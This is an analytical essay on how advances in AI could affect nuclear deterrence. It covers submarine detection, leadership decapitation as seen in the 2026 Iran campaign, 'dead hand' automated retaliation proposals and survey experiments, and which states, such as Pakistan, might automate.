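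Govind Pimpale (2026) makes the boldest recent case for the attacker in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that disarming strikes are physically possible but have been too expensive. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford dense constellations of radar satellites, which can image through cloud and at night, swarms of underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

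Pimpale bases the estimate partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and overheads about another fifth. Even if AI did all of that work for free, manufacturing costs would remain, at 31 to 51 per cent of spending, so a tenfold saving requires AI to cut those deeply as well. Pimpale argues that much of the manufacturing cost is also really engineering and testing. A smaller saving would still matter to a poor country trying to keep up, since the attacker's costs would fall while the poor country's stayed the same.

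### Submarines

A submarine at sea is much harder to find than a truck. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies listen for submarines, but modern ones are very quiet. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Tom Stefanick (2025) notes that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. He expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

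Stefanick argues that better algorithms can improve, but not remove, a trade-off in detecting submarines. A detector set to react to very faint sounds will also react to whales and passing ships, while a stricter setting will miss submarines. The defender can worsen this trade-off by jamming or by playing recordings of submarines underwater. Stefanick also observes that sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than off a distant enemy coast. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in nearby waters, protected by ships, aircraft and mines, so new sensing technology may help them catch the American submarines that come looking for theirs.

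Eli Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reached a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found a real improvement only in AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, and he judged it "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Pimpale disagrees about space-based sensors. He cites research showing that radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and says that lasers could find stationary ones within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. But he concedes that satellites would reveal a position only temporarily, and that tracking the submarine would require underwater drones that don't yet work well enough. AI is improving so quickly that forecasts over decades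 are risky, but the obstacles that Stefanick and Sanchez describe come mostly from the sea itself, and more computing power helps less with those.

Neither conclusion transfers easily to a state with one or two boats. If India has a single armed submarine on patrol, then N is 1, and the chance of losing everything at sea is p. That chance may be very small in the open ocean. But Stefanick assumes that satellites can see any submarine in port or on the surface, and an attacker who detects a lone boat leaving harbour may be able to follow it. Lieber and Press write that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during the Cold War. A small navy would struggle to provide the escorts that China and Russia use against trailing.

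### How sure an attacker must be

Even a force that would probably be destroyed in its tunnels may deter an attack. With 50 launchers and p at 0.95, an attacker should expect two or three to survive, and each might carry a weapon able to destroy a city. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a US president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubted that the president would accept this without question. The optimists described in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* make much the same argument as Wohlstetter's critics did in the 1950s.

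History gives them some support. Ludvik writes that strong states have contemplated disarming small nuclear powers in several crises but have never done so. He attributes this largely to non-nuclear factors, above all the damage the weaker side could do with conventional weapons, but also alliances, norms and geography. The record therefore doesn't establish that a few doubtful warheads deterred an attack. It also comes from a period when sensors were worse.

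Missile defence weakens the optimists' argument that a single surviving missile is enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think American defences would probably stop one lone intercontinental missile, though they would do much worse against a large salvo. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an online forum, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 during its ascent, because only a few would be overhead at launch. Although defences on that scale don't exist, a state that expects to have one or two missiles left can't be confident that either would get through, so it has good reason to want more survivors than the optimists' argument requires.

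### Weapons lost and command lost

The chance of retaliation, which depends on command as well as on weapons, can be written as a product of three probabilities:

R = S × O × T

Here S is the probability that at least one usable weapon survives, O is the probability that someone or something then orders its use, and T is the probability that the order reaches the crew and they obey it. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the three can be multiplied even if one strike damages both the weapons and the command system. R is the probability that a weapon is launched, and doesn't account for whether it gets past the defences.

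In an illustrative state whose leader is easy to kill and has named no deputy, S might be 0.6, O 0.3 and T 0.7. R is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.13. An automated system that raises O to 0.95 and T to 0.9 would increase R to 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.51. This makes retaliation about four times as likely without adding weapons or helping more of them survive.

The gain is large because command was the weak part. If the same state instead hid its weapons well enough to raise S to 1 but left its command system unchanged, R would be only 0.21. But R can never exceed S, so if an attack leaves just a 5 per cent chance that any weapon survives, the same automation raises R only from about 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Automation also adds little for a state whose deputies and radios would have worked anyway.

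The improvement in T requires more than automating the order, because an order from a computer in a bunker will not reach the missile units if the attack has cut the lines to them. If O rises to 0.95 but T stays at 0.7, R is 0.40. The Soviet Union built Perimeter's command rockets to deal with this problem. Crews of truck-mounted missiles still have to drive out, raise the missile and fire it, and they have to fetch the warheads first if the state stores them separately. The sensors that trigger the system must also survive.

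The factors are linked by time, because S depends on when the launch order arrives. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that killing leaders would be unlikely to prevent retaliation, but could delay it for minutes or hours while the attacker hunts for the remaining weapons. Suppose 20 launchers survive the first wave, and the attacker then destroys a tenth of the remainder every hour. After six hours of confusion over who is in charge, about 11 are left. If an automated system sent the order within the first hour, about 18 or more would be left to receive it. Automation can therefore keep some weapons from being lost to later strikes.

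To save weapons from the first strike, the system would have to launch them before impact, using an early trigger such as a radar track. The weapons must also be ready to fire. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If a crew needs 20 minutes to bring its launcher out of a tunnel and prepare to fire, removing the leader's decision will not save that launcher.

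### Iran, 2026

The US and Israeli campaign against Iran is the best recent evidence on what happens when a state attacks an enemy's leaders and missile launchers together. The attackers were trying to prevent retaliation by a state with missiles on trucks and in tunnels, which is close to the problem an attacker would face in North Korea, although Iran had no nuclear weapons and the attackers used none. North Korean state media have cited the campaign in defence of their country's own arsenal.

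The attack began on 28 February by targeting Iran's leaders. American and Israeli intelligence knew where senior Iranians would be at 9.40 that morning, according to the Busselton Dunsborough Times' *How the assault on Iran unfolded* (2026). Officials told Fox News that the attackers chose that time because the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be meeting several of his subordinates. The problem of linked outcomes applied to these leaders because one piece of intelligence exposed many of them at once.

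Israeli aircraft killed Khamenei in his Tehran compound. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* also lists among the dead the defence minister, the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the secretary of the Defence Council and the head of Khamenei's military office. CBS reported that at least 40 leaders were killed. A US official counted nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. The strikes hit Guard headquarters and command sites, air defences, missile bases and launchers, including dozens of launchers at one base north of Tabriz.

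Iran fired back the same day. An Israeli military correspondent counted 170 ballistic missiles aimed at Israel and at American bases in the region. Fortune (2026) reported that by the next day Iran had fired at "an ever-widening list of targets" in Israel and the Gulf states. Iran had no new supreme leader until 8 March, when Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, but its units kept firing in the meantime.

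Iran had prepared for this in the years after the US invasion of Iraq, when the Guard's commander divided it into 31 commands that could each fight alone if the others were destroyed. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, said that units were operating in an "independent and somewhat isolated" way, on general instructions given in advance, according to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* (2026). Araghchi had an obvious interest in saying that bombing the capital was pointless, but the continued launches fit his account. Khamenei had also reportedly chosen the parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, as a "de facto deputy" to command the armed forces if the United States attacked, according to the institute's report for 1 March.

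In the formula's terms, Iran kept O and T high without automation, because its officers had their orders, or something close to them, before the bombing began. This counts against the idea that killing a state's leader reliably stops it from launching its missiles. It is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, because a leader may be willing to let 31 commanders fire conventional missiles but not to let any of them start a nuclear war.

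The first day's retaliation was also weak. Iran fired at Israel in 20 barrages, reportedly of only two to four missiles each, and the institute judged the rate and scale to be well below those of the June 2025 war. It thought the strikes on launchers and bases were probably working. The loss of commanders may also have weakened the response. SETA, a Turkish research foundation, estimated that partial decapitation could slow Iran's response for the first 24 to 72 hours. The launch figures alone can't separate the two causes. A state with conventional missiles can recover from a slow start later in the war, but a state with 60 warheads might lose most of them in those 72 hours.

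The launchers were hard to destroy. After five weeks and more than 12,300 American strikes on targets in Iran, US intelligence assessed that about half of them were intact, while Israeli officials put the operational share at 20 to 25 per cent. Haley Britzky, Natasha Bertrand and colleagues, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, attributed much of the gap to launchers that bombing had buried or sealed inside tunnels, which the Israelis did not count and the Americans may have. Crews had also managed to fire and move before aircraft could find them.

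S has to count usable weapons, because a launcher can survive an attack but be buried so deeply that its crew needs a week to dig it out. It can't take part in a prompt second strike, though it may matter again after that week. By early May, a month into a ceasefire, Iran had about 75 per cent of its pre-war mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its missiles, a US official said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). It had reopened almost all of its underground storage sites. President Trump put the missile figure at 18 or 19 per cent. The intelligence estimate is more credible, since it fits a separate finding in the Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

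Even the Israeli count, the most favourable to the attackers, implies that they had destroyed or trapped no more than 80 per cent of the launchers after five weeks. At p = 0.80, the chance of eliminating a force of 20 is about 1 per cent. The comparison is rough, because Iran began the war with some 2,500 ballistic missiles spread over a large country, and an attacker facing 60 warheads could concentrate on far fewer targets. That attacker could also use nuclear weapons against tunnels that conventional bombs only blocked. But it would have hours instead of weeks, and any launcher it missed might carry a nuclear warhead.

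In *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, Bruce Bennett (2026) notes that Iran's structure of government survived even though the United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, Israel flew 700 fighter sorties, and both had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. He thinks intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good. Kim would therefore be harder to kill than Khamenei was, but his death could still disrupt a nuclear response because he alone commands North Korea's nuclear weapons, whereas Iran's missile units had instructions they could follow without Khamenei.

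## Whether a machine makes the threat to retaliate more believable

Kim could also survive an attack and decide not to retaliate. Suppose American conventional weapons destroyed 55 of his 60 warheads but left his cities standing. Firing the remaining five would not bring back what he had lost, and the United States would probably respond by destroying his government and much of the country. He might therefore hold fire, and an attacker who expected this would have less to fear from the surviving warheads.

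A threat to retaliate deters only if the opponent expects the state to carry it out. Once an attack has come, retaliation can no longer prevent it, so a leader who weighs only the consequences from that moment on may decide not to retaliate. An opponent can foresee this and may doubt the threat from the start. Some strategists think a machine could remove this doubt, because the opponent can't count on a leader's reluctance if the launch doesn't depend on the leader's choice.

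In the formula R = S × O × T, O is the probability of an order to retaliate. Without automation, O is the probability that a person with authority is alive and in contact, multiplied by the probability that this person is willing to give the order. If these are 0.9 and 0.5, O is 0.45. Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of these probabilities, so a machine that made retaliation more likely would not deter attackers who did not believe it would retaliate.

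Even if an attacker believes that a machine makes retaliation more likely, his decision may not change. An attacker who would gain G by striking, and lose C if the other side retaliated, has reason to hold back when R × C is greater than G, where R is the chance of retaliation. If he values a city twenty times as much as disarming his enemy, any chance above 5 per cent of losing one is enough to deter him, and raising it from 45 to 95 per cent does not affect his choice. The increase matters more if he expects to gain a great deal, perhaps because he thinks his enemy is about to strike, or if he expects his defences to stop most of the missiles.

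### Commitment and chance

The reasoning goes back to Schelling's account of commitment, in which someone gains bargaining power by giving up a choice. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the car should win, because the other driver can see that he must swerve himself to prevent a crash. Schelling and Kahn both used this example in the mid-1960s.

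Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to make him stop.

Automated retaliation would put pressure on an opponent in two ways. It commits a state to respond to an attack, and because sensors and software can fail, it also creates some risk of an unintended launch. The commitment is more useful for deterring an attack because it threatens the opponent only if he attacks. A malfunction could hurt him even if he does nothing, so the risk of one gives him a reason to want the crisis to end but doesn't make it safe for him to hold back.

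Governments can also make nuclear threats more believable without automation. They can keep missiles ready to fire at short notice, give subordinates advance authority to launch, or make public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon. A leader can also try to seem mad. In each case a person still has to decide to launch. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who thought that automation solves this problem because a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

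An automated system makes the threat to retaliate more believable only if the opponent knows that it exists and believes that it is switched on and that nobody can call it off. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, so the system did not meet the first condition. According to former Soviet officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues, it was meant to influence Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they were confident that retaliation would follow their deaths. Perimeter is therefore poor evidence that a dead hand deters an enemy.

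Whether the system can be called off matters less if the attack kills the leader. If he survives, an attacker could still doubt that he would let the retaliation go ahead. Kim, with five warheads left and his cities intact, would no longer have to order a launch, but he could still stop one. A short countdown or a broken link to the machine might prevent that, but it would also prevent him from stopping a mistaken launch.

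### The Estonia experiments

*Delegating Destruction*, the published version of *Out of the Loop*, reports three survey experiments in Britain that tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 in which Russia, still led by Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. All first read a vague threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read one in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. About half read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that Russian AI systems would launch automatically if sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft,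 and that a computer would make the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz found that explicit threats had a large effect with or without automation. The share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

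Automation strengthened the threat further. Participants who read that a computer would decide put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would. Of those who read about the computer, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. They also put the chance of a mistaken launch, even if NATO did not cross the line, about 13 points higher. Fear of such a mistake may have added to their caution, since perceived credibility explained only part of automation's effect on support for crossing the line.

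In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the public. They weakened the wording by removing the statements that Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real automated system might include an override. Automation still raised the perceived chance of both deliberate and accidental nuclear use. Its effect on support for crossing the line was in the same direction as before but was not statistically significant.

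The third study, in October 2024, used the weaker wording with 117 British Members of Parliament. Because the group was small, each MP read every version of the threat. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague threat, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat under Putin's control, and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. The last two figures are practically the same, yet support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower, or ten or eleven MPs, when the threat was automated.

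| Effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up about 12 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Up about 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

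The theory predicts that automation makes nuclear use seem more likely, and that people back down for that reason. Only the first study, which had the starkest wording, found both changes. The second found a clear change only in beliefs about the likelihood of nuclear use, while among the MPs only support for crossing the line clearly changed.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and so leaned towards avoiding the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The second explanation would not apply well to a disarming attack, because a government that decides not to attack North Korea breaks no promise to an ally and so has less need of an excuse.

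The experiments also differ greatly from the situation of a state with a small arsenal. Russia has thousands of warheads, and in the scenario it threatens to use them first to protect a conquest. That threat is doubtful because NATO could retaliate. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack should already be more believable, so automation would add less. Schwartz and Horowitz write that nuclear weapons appear to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's homeland, and that the serious disagreement is about other uses of nuclear threats. They mention that leaders without a secure second strike might see automation as a way to deter decapitation, but they did not test this.

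The participants were answering a survey, with no lives at stake and no advisers or intelligence reports to consult. The scenario also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, whereas a real government would worry about whether it was.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known modern proposal for automated retaliation was for the United States, which needs it much less than North Korea does. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) worried mainly that a president might not have time to understand the warning, choose a response and send the order before the attack destroyed the communications needed to do so. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes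 after launch. New Russian weapons were also harder to detect.

Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the president decide in advance how to respond to an attack. An AI system would detect the attack, choose among the responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They also described three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own fast missiles near Russia and China to frighten them into arms control. They wrote that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, not which option the government chose.

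O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the premise. He wrote that Russia's new Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long distance, which gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of the command that runs American nuclear forces. Cruise missiles launched off the coast could hit Washington, but that had been true for decades. Most importantly, some American missile submarines are always at sea, and a president who knows they will survive does not have to respond within six minutes.

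O'Brien also doubted that a computer could handle the evidence. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that beat the best human players of Go, but Go players can see every piece on the board. He argued that in a war, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and then start destroying them. AI has since become much better at interpreting incomplete and ambiguous material, so O'Brien's general doubt is less convincing now. His point about lost and falsified data has held up better, because even a more capable model depends on the data it receives.

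Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nobody in the department supported AI more strongly than he did, but that he made an exception for nuclear command and control, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019).

Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, took AI more seriously than the dead hand. They identified 99 parts of the American command system from public sources and, after interviewing specialists, judged that about 39 per cent could plausibly use deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. These included radio receivers and signal processors. None of these uses would require a machine to decide on a launch, though they warned that errors could build up as one system passed its results to the next.

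Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He admitted that the title was meant to provoke, but said the aim was to draw attention to an outdated command system. He also objected that sceptics expected AI to be perfect when people under stress make mistakes too. In his view, layered safeguards had helped the United States avoid nuclear disasters and could do the same with AI.

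*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) made the proposal more specific, describing a system with a manual and an automatic mode. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only remind the president of that choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on what the sensors showed, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

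In a crisis, the president would switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary, which puts the commitment argument into practice. But the president could presumably switch it back, and the adversary would have only the president's word that it was on.

### Proving that it is switched on

A state that automates its retaliation may be unable to prove this to its opponent, because the software is hidden inside the machine. Horowitz and colleagues compare such a state to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window. The driver can no longer steer, and the opponent doesn't know.

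The most direct proof would be to let the opponent inspect the system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think states are very unlikely to share the code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. For example, an enemy who learned that the system needed readings from three particular seismic stations would know to destroy them. An inspection could also quickly become outdated, since engineers could change the code the next day. Nor could inspecting a computer rule out an off switch that the leader had hidden somewhere else.

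A public test is safer but reveals less. Even an observer who fully understood the 1984 Soviet test could not have learned from it whether anyone turned on the system the following week.

The possibility of bluffing makes the threat even harder to believe. A fake system that the enemy believes in deters as well as a real one and avoids the risk of accidents, so a government that thought it could get away with a bluff would have good reason to try. Its opponents know this, and they also know that leaders seldom like to give up control over their most important decisions.

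A state can still make its claim more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader who publicly announces that the system is on puts his reputation at stake, and that an opponent may confirm this through spies or intercepted messages. The claim is also more plausible from a state losing a war, or from a dictator known to distrust his generals. Because AI has progressed rapidly, few people would now doubt that a state could build such a system.

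A machine can make the threat more believable even if the opponent isn't certain that it is on. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the system is on and can't be stopped, and a 95 per cent chance that it would then lead to a launch order. If he puts the chance of a human order at 10 per cent, the possibility of a machine raises his overall estimate to 27 per cent. If he already puts it at 60 per cent, the estimate rises only to 67 per cent. An unproven machine therefore makes a real difference mainly when the opponent doubts that people would order a launch.

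### Revenge and standing orders

The commitment argument assumes that survivors would decide whether to retaliate by calculating what it could still achieve. But people whose capital has just been destroyed, and who may have lost their families, might want revenge even if it achieved nothing. Officers might also think that failing to respond would dishonour them or betray the dead. An attacker that relied on their restraint would be risking its own cities. This risk is one reason why even sceptics about nuclear threats make an exception for self-defence. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for coercion but did not deny their value in defending the homeland.

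Orders given in advance can have a similar effect. A missile crew that has practised the same procedure for years doesn't have to work out whether retaliation makes sense, and would have to make a deliberate decision to refuse. O'Brien suggested that the United States could send its submarines out with letters of last resort, as Britain does. Such a letter is as hard to verify as a computer program, but it needs no sensors, and a commander can investigate before opening it. After Khamenei's death, Iranian units kept firing conventional missiles for days on instructions they already had.

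Human retaliation is not certain either. Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, could not say whether he would have pushed the button. Officers can also have orders to hold fire, and survivors may care more about saving those still alive than about avenging the dead.

The strength of these motives depends on the attack. After a nuclear strike on cities, an attacker would have little reason to doubt the survivors' will to retaliate, and a machine would be useful mainly if nobody with authority was left. After a precise conventional attack that destroyed most of a small arsenal and killed few civilians, the survivors would have less to avenge and much more to lose. The threat to retaliate is least believable in that case, so a machine could strengthen it most. But Perimeter's sensors would have missed such an attack. A trigger that would detect it, such as conventional strikes on missile bases,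 could also go off in a war in which the enemy was not trying to disarm the state.

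## Which states would choose automation over the alternatives

A state that is confident it could strike back has little reason to accept the risk of a machine launching by mistake. Horowitz and colleagues predicted in 2019 that the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive it will find autonomous systems, and the more risk it will accept from them. Horowitz repeated the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and named North Korea, "or even Pakistan", as states that might be tempted to automate. He called it an empirical question for the years ahead.

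The prediction by Horowitz and colleagues covers automated retaliation as well as faster early warning, uncrewed aircraft or submarines carrying nuclear weapons, and software that selects targets. They did not expect a state to adopt all of these together. A government that buys better warning software still decides for itself whether to launch, so the purchase is little evidence of whether it would ever automate that decision.

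A rough calculation shows why an insecure state should be more willing to automate. Suppose automated retaliation would lower the yearly chance of a disarming or decapitation attack by d, through deterrence, but add a yearly chance f of a mistaken launch. If the leader thinks either event would destroy the state, automation is worth having only when d is greater than f. A frightened state might put the yearly chance of attack at 2 per cent and expect automation to cut it to 1.5 per cent. It should then tolerate a mistaken launch up to once in 200 years. A secure state that expects a cut from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent should tolerate one no more than once in 10,000 years.

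These invented figures leave out the alternatives to automation. If the frightened state could first reduce the chance of attack to 1.6 per cent by naming a deputy, automation would lower it by only another tenth of a percentage point, and the tolerable rate of false triggers would fall to once in 1,000 years. The case for automation therefore depends less on how insecure a state feels now than on how insecure it would still be after trying the alternatives.

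Automation can launch a state's surviving weapons if its leader is killed before ordering retaliation, but it cannot replace weapons destroyed in the attack. A state therefore gains the most from automation when its weapons would probably survive an attack but its leader probably would not. The Soviet Union of the early 1980s, with thousands of warheads and a vulnerable leadership in Moscow, fits that description. Arsenal size is thus a poor guide to how much a state would gain from automation.

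### Would leaders and officers accept it?

The prediction assumes that a frightened leader would give up some control over the launch, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that leaders want to stay free to decide how far a conflict escalates. This is a strong objection to a system that is always on, but a weaker one to a system that the leader switches on in a crisis. It is weaker still if he is planning for a war in which he has already died, because he would have no control left to lose. But sensors may be unable to distinguish a dead leader from one whose telephone lines are down, so he would have to accept that the machine might launch while he was alive.

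Officers may resist too. Horowitz argues that militaries want systems that work, and want full control over their most destructive weapons. He thinks that even militaries that fear decapitation are unlikely to automate early warning fully, because they increasingly understand how algorithms fail. This assumes that they judge the technology accurately. Horowitz also writes that people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about as much as it deserves. His research with Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were especially likely to be overconfident in it. A military with little experience of AI could therefore adopt an unsafe system believing it to be safe.

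The weak states with the strongest motive to automate may also be the least able to do it well. To launch before its weapons are destroyed, a state needs satellites or long-range radars that can detect an attack early, and those are expensive. Seismometers and a monitor on the line to the capital cost much less, but they detect an attack only after the damage has begun. Better AI makes the readings easier to interpret, but the state would still need the expensive sensors to get early warning.

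### Autocrats and their officers

Feaver distinguished between assertive and delegative control of nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, leaders keep the weapons locked, disassembled or in the hands of trusted guards, which makes unauthorised use difficult. Under delegative control, officers in the field can fire without further approval, which makes retaliation more likely after a decapitation strike. He expected short warning times to push a state towards delegation, and distrust between leaders and officers to push it towards assertive control.

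An autocrat with a nearby enemy may fear both an attack and a coup. Delegating launch authority gives nuclear weapons to people who might overthrow him, and naming a successor creates a rival with a reason to want him dead. A democratic leader can name a deputy at much less political risk, because ambitious colleagues have legal ways to replace him. Automation seems to give the autocrat a way to retaliate without empowering a subordinate.

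*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also argues that autocrats have reason to welcome systems that need fewer soldiers, since they often promote officers for loyalty and keep rival forces to balance one another. A machine would not refuse a launch order out of hidden opposition to the regime, and it would leave fewer people between the ruler and the weapons. Horowitz accepts that autocrats might at first distrust AI because they want to make decisions themselves, but he suspects that distrust of their own people could outweigh this.

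The machine would still depend on engineers, technicians and guards, any of whom might learn how to disable it or set it off. A coup could also look like an attack, because plotters who killed the ruler and cut communications with the capital would produce some of the same signals as a decapitation strike. Knowing this might deter them, but if it did not, the coup could trigger a nuclear launch unless the system also required evidence of foreign weapons. The Soviet record counts against any simple link between autocracy and automation, since Marshal Akhromeev rejected Perimeter's automatic trigger, according to one of the system's designers.

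### What else a worried state could do

The alternatives repair different parts of the second strike, so a state may need more than one.

| Measure | What it improves | Main costs and risks |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | Survival of weapons | Takes years and scarce nuclear material, and does not protect the leader |
| Mobile launchers | Survival of weapons | Weapons on the road are harder to guard and more exposed to accidents |
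| Submarines | Survival of weapons | Several boats are needed to keep one at sea, and orders are hard to send |
| Buried or duplicate communications | Delivery of the order | Useless if nobody is left to give an order |
| A named successor | Chance of an order | May create a rival, and the successor must stay away from the leader |
| Predelegation | Chance of an order and its delivery | More people can start a nuclear war |
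| Launch on warning | Survival of weapons and chance of an order | Needs good sensors and ready missiles, and leaves minutes to detect a false alarm |
| Automated retaliation | Chance of an order, and its delivery if the system has its own transmitters | Can launch by mistake, and needs sensors that survive |

The closest alternatives to automation are naming a successor and predelegating launch authority, because all three can supply an order when the leader cannot. Submarines are a less direct alternative, because a country with a submarine safely at sea may still worry that nobody will be alive to give the captain an order.

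States mostly seem to improve their weapons before turning to automation. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, write that a state worried about AI-assisted attacks could add silos, make its missiles more mobile or adopt launch on warning. They note that nearly all nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. Even in the United States, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed truck-mounted intercontinental missiles as a backup in case new sensors made US submarines easier to find.

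Horowitz notes that larger arsenals or better launch vehicles might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. If so, an arms control agreement that stopped a weak state from building more launchers could make automation more attractive to it.

The choice also depends on what a state wants its weapons to do. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), the political scientist Vipin Narang sorted the postures of smaller nuclear powers into three types. A state with a catalytic posture tries to draw in a powerful friend, usually the United States, by hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. A state with an assured retaliation posture threatens a nuclear response to a nuclear attack. A state with an asymmetric escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first if it is losing a conventional war.

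Automated retaliation suits assured retaliation best, because sensors can detect an attack on the homeland. A catalytic posture depends on diplomacy during a crisis, which a machine that fires on its own could ruin. Asymmetric escalation depends on a judgement about how badly a ground war is going, which is much harder to reduce to sensor readings.

### Pakistan

Apart from North Korea, Pakistan comes closest to the insecure state that Horowitz and colleagues describe. India has stronger conventional forces, and its missiles can reach Pakistani cities within minutes. During the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, and one strike targeted the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to the prime minister who said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried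 a nuclear warhead. They think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster.

The incentive to automate is stronger for warning than for retaliation. Pakistan normally stores its warheads apart from its missiles, so no software could have launched a nuclear missile within 45 seconds. The adviser also had a political reason to stress how reckless the Indian strike was. If Pakistan kept missiles armed and ready during a future crisis, faster decisions would matter more, but mistakes would also be more serious.

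Pakistan's National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and military chiefs chaired by the prime minister, formally decides on nuclear use. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, develops and guards the weapons and carries out the Authority's decisions. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former Pakistani brigadier, writes in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019) that the military has in practice directed the nuclear programme since 1977. He adds that a 2007 ordinance allowed the Authority's chairman to delegate any or all of his powers to the head of the division or to anyone else he thought suitable. Pakistan has therefore had a legal way to keep retaliation possible without automating it.

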